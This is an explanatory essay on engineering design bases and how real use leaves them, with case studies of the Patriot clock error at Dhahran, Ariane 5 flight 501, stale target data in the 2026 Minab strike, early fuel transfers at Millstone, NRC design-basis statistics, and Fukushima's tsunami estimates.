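# Design-basis assumptions about the operating environment, and how deployment violates them

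## What a design basis is and what it promises

A design basis is the set of functions an engineered system must perform and the range of conditions chosen as the bounds for its design. Engineers settle it early because they can't size a beam or a pump, or decide how to test a program, until they have decided what load, flow or input it must handle. The term is best known from nuclear power, where it has a legal definition, but the practice is general. A bridge has a design wind speed, and a dam has a design flood. A medical prediction model has the population of patients whose records its developers used to build and test it, whether or not anyone documented that population.

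Safety depends on these bounds because the evidence that a system is safe comes from analysis and tests, which always cover only some conditions. When people use the system outside those conditions, the evidence no longer applies, even if every part is sound and no alarm goes off. The problem is worse for developers of language models and software agents, because the conditions under which people use these systems are hard even to list.

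### The regulator's definition

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's civilian reactors, defines a design basis in section 50.2 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations. The definition, in the eCFR's *Definitions*, covers the functions that a structure, system or component has to perform and the values, or ranges of values, "chosen for controlling parameters as reference bounds for design". A controlling parameter is a quantity on which the function depends, such as a pressure or a flow rate. The US Department of Energy's *Design Basis* uses almost identical wording.

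"Chosen" is an important word here. Measurements inform a bound, but a person or a committee still has to pick it.

The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, gives worked examples in *Guidance and Examples for Identifying 10 CFR 50.2 Design Bases* (2000). One is the auxiliary feedwater system of a pressurized water reactor. Its function is to carry leftover heat away from the core when the main water supply to the steam generators fails. Its bounds include the minimum flow the pumps must reach within a set number of seconds against a stated maximum pressure, and the number of hours the system must work without alternating-current power. The guidance leaves most such figures blank because they differ from plant to plant, but it gives some for the emergency diesel generators. While the generators take up their load, their voltage must never fall below 75% of its nominal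 value, nor their frequency below 95%.

According to a note to the feedwater example, the system relies on other systems for its start signals, electrical power and control-room indications. So the "environment" in a design basis includes neighbouring equipment as well as weather and earthquakes, and by the same reasoning it includes the people who operate that equipment.

### Where the bounds come from

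No one can build for all conditions, so a designer has to set a limit. For wind, flood and ground motion, there is nearly always a rarer and worse case than the one designed for, and each increase in protection requires more material, space or money. Some demands also conflict, as when thicker walls make a vehicle safer in a collision but harder to stop.

The easiest way to set a bound is to follow custom. The federal definition allows bounds taken from generally accepted "state of the art" practice, and NEI gives the example of a plant that takes a figure of 99% efficiency for its charcoal filters from an NRC guide. A customary figure reflects the experience of earlier plants, but also their circumstances, which may differ from the new plant's. The general design criteria for US reactors, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *10 CFR 50 App A*, therefore require designers to check that a recognized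 code is applicable, adequate and sufficient before they rely on it.

Engineers can calculate a bound by postulating an accident. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #17* describes such accidents as events that nobody expects during a reactor's lifetime but that analysts suppose anyway, such as a rupture of the largest pipe connected to the reactor vessel. Engineers work out how high the rupture would raise the pressure in the containment, the leak-tight structure around the reactor. Other parts must then be designed for that pressure. In NEI's example for a boiling water reactor, motor-operated isolation valves must be able to close against the calculated peak within a set number of seconds, and the containment must keep its leakage within limits for at least 30 days afterwards.

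For natural hazards, the bound is usually statistical. Suppose a site's design flood has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being exceeded in any year. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one larger flood over 40 years of operation is 1 − 0.999⁴⁰, or about 3.9%. With a 1 in 10,000 design flood, it is about 0.4%. Which of these is tolerable depends on the consequences of flooding. Under draft NRC guidance from July 2026, parts whose failure would have worse consequences must withstand rarer events.

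The obligation then ends at the bound. Section 53.415 of the federal rules, in the eCFR, requires protection against earthquakes, floods and other external hazards "up to the design-basis external hazard levels". Anything past those levels is "beyond design basis". NRC's *Beyond design-basis accidents* applies that label to possible accident sequences that were not fully considered in the design process because they seemed too unlikely. Analysts may still study such sequences to understand what a plant can withstand and to plan extra mitigation, according to *Beyond Design Basis*, a page from EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute.

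"Too unlikely" is a judgement made at a particular date, and the NRC has had to revise it. In its July 2026 proposed rule, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, the agency says operating experience and risk studies led it to add requirements for events outside the original set, including station blackout (the loss of all alternating-current power) and disturbances in which the reactor fails to shut down automatically.

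The same proposal would keep the definition of design bases and add definitions of "design basis event" and "beyond design basis event", with guidance that sorts events by how often their initiating cause occurs. According to the NRC's August 2026 slides on the proposal, events would fall into three grades of treatment. The strictest would keep the traditional conservative methods. The middle one would let analysts assume realistic conditions and count on all equipment that the initiating event has not disabled. Events in the lowest grade would get no regulatory treatment unless they are named in a regulation. The agency expected to publish a final rule in December 2026.

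Part of the reason is that the traditional list of events assumes a large water-cooled reactor, so it fits other designs poorly. Frequency thresholds would make the choice of bounds more explicit, but they would rest on estimates of how often things go wrong in reactors, some of which have hardly run.

### A safety claim as a conditional

Everything above has the same logical form. Call the environment assumptions A₁, A₂, … Aₙ, where each is a single statement about the conditions of use, such as "the flood stays below six metres" or "the system runs for less than eight hours at a time". Call the guarantee G. The safety claim is then:

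if A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ, then G.

The operating envelope is the set of conditions in which all the assumptions hold. For an automated system, the written statement of that envelope is its operational design domain (ODD), a term that originated in automated driving.

A conditional of this kind is false only when every assumption holds and the guarantee fails anyway. If even one assumption is false, the system is outside the envelope, and neither an accident nor a smooth run there tests the claim. The claim leaves the outcome there open, so people who buy a system with a safety certificate are in a much weaker position than most of them suppose.

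Suppose the maker of an old office lift with no load sensor claims that the brake will hold the car at any floor if the load is at most 600 kg and a mechanic inspects the brake every month. One morning a removal firm loads 700 kg of paper, and the lift goes up to the fifth floor as usual. The claim doesn't cover a 700 kg load, so it gave no grounds for expecting the lift to work or to fail. The lift worked because its maker had built in some margin.

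But the maker included the margin for a reason, perhaps to allow for worn brake linings or a crowd of heavy passengers, and the removal firm has used it to carry paper. If the firm makes the same trip ten times, people will start to believe that the lift can carry 700 kg. Ten trips are some evidence about the brake in its present state, but very little about how it will perform after a month's wear, which the rating had to cover.

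The envelope is dependable only if all of its assumptions hold together. If a claim rests on 20 assumptions and each holds 99% of the time, independently of the rest, all 20 hold only about 82% of the time. Real assumptions are seldom independent (a heat wave can strain a plant's cooling and the electricity grid on the same afternoon), so the figure is only a rough guide, but it shows how a long list of assumptions can be unsafe to rely on even when each one is safe individually.

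The claim is also useless to anyone who does not know what the assumptions are. The nuclear industry lost track of some of its own, according to the NRC's December 2000 regulatory guide, which endorsed NEI's guidance. In the mid-1980s, inspectors found that some plant owners had not adequately maintained their design-bases information, and most owners then began programmes to find or regenerate the missing documents. In 1996 the NRC staff again found weaknesses at some plants, including signs that the safety analysis report no longer matched the plant or its operating procedures. The staff and the industry agreed that the design bases were important, but had not agreed on how to apply the legal definition of the term.

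### Faults, design errors and envelope exits

A system can fail to deliver its guarantee, G, for three reasons. Let E be the operating envelope and W the set of conditions in which the system, as it actually is, delivers G. The safety claim is that every condition in E is also in W.

In a component fault, a part stops meeting its specification and W shrinks. For example, a spring in the lift's brake cracks, and the car slips with only 400 kg aboard. In a design error, every part meets its specification and the load is within limits, but the safety claim was false from the start because W never covered E. For example, the designer miscalculated, and the brake slips at 550 kg.

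In an envelope exit, the lift is exactly as its maker intended and the claim is true, but the conditions have moved outside E. They may stay inside W for a while, which is why the 700 kg of paper arrived safely. Nobody knows where W ends because nobody has had a reason to find out.

Faults, design errors and envelope exits call for different remedies. A mechanic can repair a fault, and an engineer can correct a design error. After an envelope exit there may be nothing in the machine to repair, so engineers have to either bring the conditions back inside the limits or redo the analysis for wider ones. The usual defences also work less well against envelope exits, because maintenance is meant to find parts that have changed and acceptance tests are meant to find errors within the specified range. A duplicate computer protects against a hardware fault in the other, but if both run the same program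 on the same out-of-range input, both will produce the same wrong answer.

Nuclear engineers use the phrase "outside its design bases" for something different from an envelope exit. Under NEI's guidance, the phrase applies to a containment that turns out not to meet its design pressure, because the safety analysis relies on that pressure. It applies to feedwater piping that falls short of the design pressure in its engineering code only if the piping has degraded so far that the system could no longer remove heat as the analysis assumes. In both examples the hardware falls short of a figure because of a fault or a design error, whereas in an envelope exit the hardware meets the figure but operating conditions exceed it.

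The line between a design error and an envelope exit is less firm than the set notation suggests, because it depends on what the designer included in E. If anyone could have foreseen that office tenants would move paper by lift, then a 600 kg limit with no sensor to enforce it looks like a poor design, and calling the overload "misuse" looks like an excuse. If the assumptions were never written down, the dispute has no clear answer. Both sides may be sincere when, after an accident, the maker says that the operator left the envelope and the operator says that no envelope was ever set.

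### Four routes out of the envelope

Conditions can leave an operating envelope by at least four routes:

- The use changes: people give the system a task, a setting or a running time that its designers did not plan for, as when crews in the 1991 Gulf War kept a Patriot air-defence battery running for days.
- Working practice changes: operators or maintenance staff depart from the procedures that the safety analysis took for granted.
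- Knowledge of the surroundings changes: new evidence shows that a hazard is greater than the designers believed, as happened with tsunami estimates for the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan.
- The data change: the cases that a model meets in use come to differ statistically from those on which its developers built and tested it, a difference known as distribution shift.

Changed knowledge differs from the other cases because the surroundings may not have changed at all. If a coast could always produce a ten-metre wave, the assumption of a six-metre maximum was false on the day the plant opened, and the new study only reveals the error. The plant may have run safely for decades by then, and its owner has to decide whether to spend money on the basis of an estimate. The safety record is nearly irrelevant to a wave expected once in a thousand years, even though it seems like a reason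 not to spend the money.

Use, practice and data can each change suddenly, but they often drift, leaving the design basis in small steps. The lift carries 610 kg one week and 620 kg a few weeks later, while the mechanic's monthly visit slips to every six weeks. Each step looks much like the one before, and the people involved compare today's load with yesterday's, which was fine, instead of with the limit on the plate.

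## Military and space systems used in ways their designers had not assumed

On 25 February 1991, in the last days of the Gulf War, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to engage a Scud, an Iraqi short-range ballistic missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, and the Patriot system had no plate showing how long it could run. A House subcommittee asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, whether software was to blame. GAO concluded in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) that it was, because the battery's time calculation contained an error that grew with every hour of operation.

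The evidence for this is good but indirect. GAO's staff read the relevant code, redid the key calculations and took part in a simulation, but they had no recording from the battery. *Deadly Round-Off Error* (Saǧlam, 2016), a student paper that brings together the technical literature on the failure, reports that the battery had collected no hard technical data.

### A mobile system in a fixed position

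The Patriot's designers expected it to operate in Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2, or 1,500 miles per hour. They also made it mobile, so that a battery could avoid detection by operating for only a few hours at one location. In the Gulf War, the Army generally put its Patriots in permanent positions and used them against Scuds flying at about Mach 5. One crew at Dhahran left its battery running for over four days.

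The Army knew that the Patriot's target had changed. Saǧlam writes that upgrades tested in 1986 and 1987 had given the system some ability to intercept ballistic missiles. GAO counts six software modifications during the conflict, made as the Army learned more about how Scuds fly.

Running time got much less attention, perhaps because the expectation of short runs came from a tactical decision about concealment, which had no obvious connection to arithmetic. A battery presumably has to shut down before it moves, and restarting it resets its clock to zero, so crews who moved regularly kept clearing an error they didn't know about. They lost that protection when they stayed in a fixed position, and the equipment gave no warning of this.

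### How a tenth of a second became 687 metres

A Patriot radar begins by searching its whole beam. When it detects an object with the characteristics of a Scud, the computer predicts where the object should appear next from its speed and the time of the last detection. The system then processes only radar returns from a limited region around the predicted position, called the range gate. If the object appears inside the gate, the system treats it as a confirmed Scud and can fire. If the gate is in the wrong place, the missile lies outside it and the system discards the first detection as a false alarm. Saǧlam reports that the operators at Dhahran saw no sign of the Scud, although they were expecting it because another unit had tracked it on its way to them.

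The computer counted time as a whole number of tenths of a second since the last start. To convert the count to seconds, the program multiplied it by 0.1. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimal:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… (binary)

The computer's registers held only 24 bits, so the program had to cut the expansion short. Skeel, in *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, a short analysis from July 1992, worked backwards from GAO's figures and found that they fit a value cut off after 23 binary digits, which equals 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰). The missing part is 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, so the clock lost about 0.000000095 seconds at every tick. In 100 hours there are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 ticks, and the total loss is

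3,600,000 × 0.0000000954 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

That is a tiny fraction of four days, but a Scud covers more than half a kilometre in the time. GAO's table gives the effect on the range gate:

| Hours of continuous running | Clock error (seconds) | Approximate shift of range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 (target outside the gate beyond about this point) |
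| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 72 | 0.2472 | 494 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

The Patriot could not track a Scud once its range gate had shifted by 50% or more, which happened after about 20 hours of continuous operation. After 100 hours, the shift was five times as large.

The table is slightly inconsistent with GAO's text. Dividing the table's shifts by its clock errors gives a missile speed of about 2,000 metres per second, but the text gives 3,750 miles per hour, or about 1,680 metres per second. At the slower speed, the shift after 100 hours would be roughly 575 metres, which would still put the Scud far outside the gate. The difference does not affect the 20-hour limit, which comes from measured percentages.

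The error in the gate's position is proportional to the target's speed multiplied by the running time, so exceeding the original design assumptions for both compounded the error. For an aircraft at Mach 2 and a battery four hours into its run, the same clock drift would move the gate by about 9 metres.

Skeel points out that a slow clock should not have caused this much trouble, because the computer needs only the time between two radar pulses to track a missile. If it converts both times using the same slightly low value for 0.1, subtracting one from the other removes nearly all of the error. For pulses a second apart, the remaining error is about a millionth of a second, in which a Scud travels less than 2 millimetres.

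According to Skeel, programmers adapting the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles during the Gulf conflict added a subroutine that converted clock time more accurately. The program needed it in about half a dozen places, but they did not insert it in all of them. The computer therefore subtracted a less accurate time for one pulse from a more accurate time for another, and the whole accumulated error of 0.34 seconds stayed in the result. The calculated interval was too long, so the predicted position lay too far along the missile's path.

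Skeel attributes this account only to "further inquiries", and GAO does not mention the subroutine. But the account explains why an error in absolute time affected tracking at all, which GAO's version leaves unclear. If it is right, the error would have been harmless in the original software even after 100 hours, and the Army made long running times dangerous when it changed the program to handle the departure from the design basis that it knew about. The failure then required both a design error in the modification and a running time outside the design envelope, and a crew could have avoided the effects of both by restarting its battery every few hours.

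### A warning without a number

On 11 February, two weeks before the failure, the Army's Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, which maintained the software, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20% after eight hours of continuous running. Israeli commanders had connected data recorders to their Patriots, but US commanders had decided not to because they believed that a recorder could cause an unexpected shutdown. The system had no built-in recorder, and Saǧlam counts only 14 portable ones for the 26 batteries in Saudi Arabia and Israel.

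Commanders who expected a missile attack had good reason to keep untried equipment away from the radar, but doing so left the Army with few measurements of how its own batteries performed in conditions they were not built for.

The shift is proportional to time, so 20% after eight hours means 50% after 20. According to GAO, Army officials never used the Israeli data to calculate this. They confirmed the loss of accuracy and wrote a correction, which they released on 16 February. But they thought the Israeli experience was atypical and assumed that other users were not running their systems for eight hours or more at a time. They could have checked that assumption by asking the crews, but Saǧlam presumes that no one tried.

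On 21 February the office warned Patriot users in a message that "very long run times" could shift the range gate and that a software change was coming. The message did not define "very long". Officials later explained that more detailed guidance had seemed unnecessary because they presumed no one would run a battery long enough to lose targets, an assumption that only the users could have corrected.

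The battery at Dhahran had been running for about 100 hours when the attack came, so it must have started at about the time the message went out. Its crew could have read the warning and agreed with it without knowing when it would start to apply to them. An office that had a few hours in mind might call eight hours very long, but soldiers guarding an air base around the clock would see it as a normal shift.

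If commanders had been given a number, they could have fixed the problem easily. Switching the system off and on again took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock. Three restarts a day would have taken a battery out of action for less than five minutes in total and kept the shift to about 20%. Some commanders might still have objected to a minute and a half without radar, but they would have known the risk of not restarting.

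The corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the strike. Army officials attributed the delay to difficulty arranging transport in wartime. Saǧlam adds that the cassettes, which had reached Riyadh on 24 February, did not have the highest delivery priority. The Project Office later ran an endurance test to look for other effects of long run times.

With a correct clock, the battery could have tracked the Scud and fired at it, but the 28 soldiers might still have died. Skeel mentions serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

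### Ariane 5 flight 501

The first Ariane 5, a European rocket, failed five years later because of an assumption that engineers had considered and agreed on. It lifted off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996, veered off course, broke up and exploded at an altitude of about 3,700 metres. The causes given in the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) are better established than those at Dhahran because investigators recovered both guidance units, read out their memories and reproduced the failure in simulation.

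The units that failed were inertial reference systems, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out a rocket's attitude and movement. Ariane 5 carried two with identical hardware and software, one as a backup. Their design was practically the same as on the earlier Ariane 4. Their software included a routine that aligned the unit before launch by finding the directions of gravity and north. This routine is based on the assumption that the rocket is standing still, so its results are meaningless after lift-off.

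On Ariane 4 the routine nevertheless kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. This allowed controllers to restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without a new alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need it, but its developers kept the routine "for commonality reasons". The board presumes they thought it unwise to change software that had worked well.

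The routine calculated a value called the horizontal bias, which depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. The program converted this value from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, and about 30 seconds after lift-off the value exceeded the limit. The conversion failed and the backup unit shut itself down, as its specification required after any software exception. The active unit was running the same program and measuring the same motion, and it shut down less than a tenth of a second later.

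On Ariane 5's first flight, the inertial reference system sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the aerodynamic forces tore it apart.

The Ariane engineers designed the shutdown rule for random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. Here both units were working, but the rule shut them both down because of a calculation the rocket no longer needed.

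The engineers had known that conversions of this kind could fail. They had analysed every operation that might raise an exception and found seven variables at risk of this type of error. To keep the computer's load to at most 80% of its capacity, they protected only four. They left the other three, including horizontal bias, unprotected because they reasoned that each was either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

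This was sound on Ariane 4, because the value could not reach the limit on that rocket's early trajectory. But if the value grows in proportion to horizontal velocity, a fourfold margin on Ariane 4 would be gone on Ariane 5. The board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. It also found that the project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements and specification.

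The supplier tested the unit rigorously for environmental factors, even beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but never with the new rocket's countdown and trajectory, because the specification did not include them. A test using a turntable and simulated accelerometer signals would have exposed the failure.

Simulations of the whole flight control system could also have caught the fault. The planners had intended to include the real guidance units, but in 1992 they decided to use software models, partly because they regarded the units as already fully qualified. They also had technical reasons, such as the difficulty of generating precise enough test signals. The board accepted the technical reasons but saw a definite risk in assuming that separate qualification, or earlier use on Ariane 4, had validated the unit for Ariane 5.

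### Unstated limits and unchecked ones

Until the Israeli data arrived, nobody seems to have had a figure for how long a Patriot could track Scuds without a restart. The Ariane engineers had identified the variable that later failed and had a reason for leaving it unprotected, but nothing prompted them to review that reason when the rocket changed.

The Ariane assumption was barely stated. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no direct reference to its justification in the source code, and the large volume of project documents left the assumption "essentially obscured, though not deliberately" from outside reviewers. The unit's specification also did not list the restrictions on use that resulted from how it was built. The board thought that listing such restrictions should be mandatory for every mission-critical device, since someone could then have compared them with Ariane 5's trajectory.

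The two cases need different remedies. Engineers first have to find an unstated limit, either by testing the system for longer or harder than anyone expects to use it, or by measuring it in service as the Israelis did. Someone has to review a recorded assumption whenever the system's surroundings change, which is only possible if the record includes the conditions behind the conclusion. A record that said "large margin on an Ariane 4 trajectory" instead of "large margin of safety" would have given the next team something to check.

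An assumption that experts have approved may be more dangerous than an omission, because reviewers have less reason to question it. To address this, the board recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, setting explicit restrictions on the use of all equipment that contains software, and searching the flight code for implicit assumptions about the values that equipment supplies. It also asked reviewers to consider the substance of an argument instead of only confirming that someone has made the required checks.

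The Ariane 5 inquiry board blamed "specification and design errors". That is fair for the rocket as a whole, since its developers knew its trajectory. The guidance unit did exactly what its program would have done on Ariane 4 with the same input, but the flight took it outside its design envelope. When a team reuses a component in a system that takes it outside its envelope, the new system has a design error.

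### Target data at Minab

People who select military targets rely on their information about a building being current. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed 156 people, 120 of them children, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. The building had once been part of a military base. The New York Times (2026) reported that a fence had separated it from the base since some time between 2013 and 2016, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding still labelled it a military target when the data reached Central Command, which ran the war. *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, relayed a later US press report in which officials said that analysts had noted the change in 2019, in a system with no link to the main military intelligence database. Some Central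 Command staff had reportedly expected the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence and helps plan strikes, to flag outdated information. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in intelligence. If both accounts are accurate, these staff were relying on a check that the supplier did not regard as its job. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cites sources who blame people for the error, and adds that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared new satellite images with old ones. These press accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, and O'Connor reports that the Pentagon had not released the findings of its investigation as of 26 November 2026.

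## Nuclear plants whose practice or surroundings no longer matched the safety analysis

The owner of a US nuclear plant must submit a safety analysis report that states the conditions it has assumed. The NRC reviews the report before granting an operating licence, and anyone with access to it can compare it with what the plant does. At Millstone 1, a reactor in Waterford, Connecticut, nobody acted on a mismatch for 18 years, even though the assumption was simply a number of hours.

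### Hot fuel at Millstone

During a refuelling outage, workers move spent fuel from the reactor to a storage pool. The fuel is still hot, because fission leaves behind unstable atoms that release energy as they decay. This decay heat falls steeply at first and then more slowly. A textbook approximation, the Way–Wigner formula, gives it as a fraction of the reactor's full power:

P/P₀ ≈ 0.062 × [t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2)]

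Here t is the time since shutdown and T is the time the reactor had been running, both in seconds. After an 18-month run, the fraction is about 0.26% at 150 hours and 0.22% at 250 hours. For a reactor rated at 2,000 megawatts thermal, that is about 5.2 and 4.4 megawatts, so moving the whole core 100 hours early puts roughly 20% more heat into the pool.

Heat exchangers cool the water in the spent fuel pool. If the fuel gives off heat faster than they can remove it, the water warms at a rate that depends on its starting temperature, the amount of water and the decay heat. NRC staff concluded that a pool could heat up quickly only if workers had moved nearly the whole core into it soon after a long run at power, as workers at Millstone routinely did.

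Millstone's safety analysis covered two cases, according to the NRC's *Notice of Violation and Exercise of Enforcement Discretion* (1999). In the normal case, part of the core cooled in the reactor for 150 hours before transfer to the spent fuel pool, and the pool's own heat exchangers could remove the heat. In the "emergency" case, the full core cooled for 250 hours, and the pool also needed the shutdown cooling system, which normally serves the reactor.

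Between August 1974 and April 1991, the operator departed from these figures in 11 of 12 successive refuelling outages. In ten of those 11, it began moving the full core before 250 hours had passed, and in seven of those ten it began before 150 hours. In the other outage, it moved part of the core before 150 hours.

In most of these outages, the heat load exceeded what the pool's heat exchangers were built to remove. Operators removed the excess heat by connecting the shutdown cooling system, as the analysis of the emergency case allowed. But nobody had calculated whether the two systems together could remove the heat from fuel that had cooled for less time, and from 1980 to 1991 the operators had no written procedure for connecting them.

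The two systems kept the pool within its design limit of 150°F (about 66°C), so anyone watching the thermometer would have seen nothing wrong. The plant was outside its operating envelope but within the equipment's actual capacity, as the overloaded lift was with its 700 kg of paper.

### A rule that depends on noticing a change

The federal rule 10 CFR 50.59 deals with such departures. Under the version the NRC applied to Millstone, an owner could change the plant or procedures described in its safety analysis report without asking the agency, unless the change raised an "unreviewed safety question". But the owner had to evaluate the change and keep a written explanation of why it raised no such question.

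Millstone's operator therefore broke the rule by moving fuel early without doing the calculation. The early move might have complied if its engineers had done the calculation and the result had been good enough.

The rule works only if someone recognizes that a change is taking place. *Millstone Lessons Learned Report, Part 2* (Thompson, 1997) summarizes the utility's own analysis of why its staff did not recognize changes. The safety analysis report contained errors and omissions, and the plant's administrative process would not have kept it accurate even if followed precisely. Staff also did not fully understand how the licensing and design documents fit together.

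The early transfers began with the second refuelling outage, in 1974, so the plant did not drift past the limit. But the routine had the same effect as drift, because a crew in the 1980s following earlier practice would not have thought it was changing anything.

The operator had a good chance to notice the problem in June 1988, when it asked the NRC for permission to store more fuel in the pool. To support the request, its engineers analysed moving one third of the core after 150 hours and the full core after 250 hours, and described these assumptions as conservative. Most of the plant's actual transfers put more heat into the pool than the analysis assumed. According to the NRC, nobody who prepared or reviewed the request asked whether the scenarios matched what the plant did.

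The regulator already knew part of this, because the company had told NRC staff at a meeting eight days before the request that it moved the full core when refuelling. The NRC later decided that full-core transfers were acceptable even as a routine practice. It encouraged them to reduce other risks during shutdown. Although it could enforce the number of hours as a limit, it could not conclude that the words "abnormal" and "emergency" in the safety analysis committed the operator to making such transfers rarely.

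The question came up inside the company in June 1992, and in October 1993 the operator reported that the cooling system might have been unable to keep the pool below its limit. The report described a transfer that began at 150 hours but left out the dates of at least seven outages in which transfers had begun earlier. The NRC found "careless disregard" of its requirements but imposed no separate fine. Most of the violations were more than five years old, and the agency had already fined the company $2.1 million in 1997 for wider failures at Millstone.

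Other plants had similar problems. In a 1996 survey of refuelling practices, NRC staff found that nine sites, with 15 reactors between them, had to change either their licensing documents or their practice to make the two agree.

### How often plants and their analyses disagree

US plants filed over 3,100 reports of design-basis issues between 1985 and 1997, or about 240 a year, according to the NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, published in November 2000. These issues include conditions outside a plant's design basis, unanalysed conditions, and conditions the plant's procedures did not cover. The count is therefore a base rate for mismatches of all kinds, including both equipment that never met its specification and plants that moved outside the conditions their safety analysis assumed.

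The number of issues reported each year rose from 194 in 1995 to 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997. The plants are unlikely to have deteriorated that fast. The increase coincided with design inspections and NRC enquiries after the problems at Millstone, and plants that received more hours of engineering inspection generally reported more issues. Of the 20 plants that reported none in 1997, 13 had received less than the median number of inspection hours, so a clean record was weak evidence that a plant matched its analysis.

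Even these totals are probably too low. NRC teams inspected electrical systems 75 times between 1990 and 1993 and identified 620 design-basis issues. The study compared these findings with the plants' reports and found signs of significant under-reporting.

Errors in the original design contributed to 70% of the 1997 cases, faulty procedures to 28%, human error to 23% and later modifications to 14%. (A report could give several causes.) The design errors had been present since the plants were licensed and had remained through years of normal operation. In 119 of the 563 cases, staff found the issue by chance, through an operational problem or during routine work that had another purpose.

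Many of the individual cases suggest that most of these discrepancies were harmless paperwork problems. The NRC's *1997 Licensee Event Reports With Design-Basis Issues*, a draft appendix to the study, lists a steel bucket left on the floor of one plant's fuel pool, in a space that the licence required the plant to keep clear. At Haddam Neck, another Connecticut plant, the river water used for cooling was sometimes colder than the 35°F minimum in the analysis, but engineers found no harmful effect.

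Haddam Neck also had a limit of 1,650 pounds on loads carried over its stored fuel. In 1989 the plant removed the limit's exemption for fuel assemblies, probably because staff thought no assembly would ever weigh that much. It then adopted 24-month operating cycles, which needed heavier assemblies. As with Ariane, the assumption was reasonable at the time, but staff did not review it when the design changed.

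The study screened 449 of the 563 cases from 1997 for risk and found 99 of them, or 22%, potentially significant. It excluded the other 114, which involved earthquakes or fire, because the methods for estimating those risks were too uncertain. The potentially significant share of all 563 cases was therefore between 18% and 38%, depending on how many of the excluded cases were significant.

These percentages could be too high or too low. The screening used a generic list of important systems, which probably flagged more cases than a detailed study of each plant would have. But the draft appendix did not assess the risk when several systems were outside their design basis over several operating cycles.

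The NRC also tracks accident precursors, events that raise the probability of core damage to at least one in a million. Only about 0.5% of the design-basis reports in 1997 described a precursor, but three of the five precursors at US plants that year involved design-basis issues.

The objection is therefore right about the typical case, but it is a better reason to set priorities than to stop looking. Someone had to analyse the cold river water before anyone could call it harmless, and 99 potentially significant cases in a year is nearly one for each of the 110 plants. However, Thompson warned that checking every licensing action, regardless of importance, could take inspectors away from work that mattered more for safe operation.

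### The design wave at Fukushima Daiichi

Estimates of how high the sea could rise at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan changed after the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) built the reactors, although the sea itself did not. On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site. The plant lost electrical power and cooling, and the pressure vessels and containments failed at the three reactors that had been running.

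The original design height came from a single port. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, a 2015 assessment by the International Atomic Energy Agency, the 1966 licence assumed a tsunami of 3.122 metres. This was the level recorded at Onahama, 50 km to the south, after the 1960 earthquake in Chile. (All heights at the plant are relative to a datum at that port, about 0.7 metres below mean sea level in Tokyo Bay.)

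The natural ground was 30 to 35 metres high, but TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for the main buildings of Units 1–4 and put the seawater pumps at 4 metres. The lower site gave the buildings firm foundations and made it cheaper to pump cooling water.

Engineers in other countries also relied on historical records in the 1960s, but they commonly added a margin by assuming an earthquake larger than any on record and placing it as close to the site as possible. TEPCO added no such margin to its design tsunami.

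The estimate then changed as follows:

| Year | Basis of the estimate | Height (metres) | TEPCO's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.122 | Adopted as the design basis |
| 2002 | Japan Society of Civil Engineers (JSCE) method | 5.7 | Raised pumps |
| 2007 | Disaster plans of two prefectures | 4.7 and about 5 | None needed |
| 2008 | Trial calculation with a large earthquake off Fukushima | 8.4–10.2 at the water intakes, up to 15.7 on the site | Asked JSCE to study the question |
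| 2008 | Trial calculation based on a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 | Asked JSCE to study the question |
| 2009 | JSCE method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 | Raised pumps again |
| 2011 | Actual tsunami | 13.1, with flooding up to 15.5 | |

The IAEA found no reassessment between 1966 and 2002, but TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Analysis Report* (2012) describes one from 1994, which gave a tsunami height of 3.5 metres. The two organisations' later figures mostly agree, although for the trial calculation based on the tsunami of 869, TEPCO gives a maximum of 8.9 metres and the IAEA gives 9.2. The IAEA dates the 15.7-metre calculation to 2008 in its main discussion and to 2009 in its summary, and TEPCO's account supports 2008.

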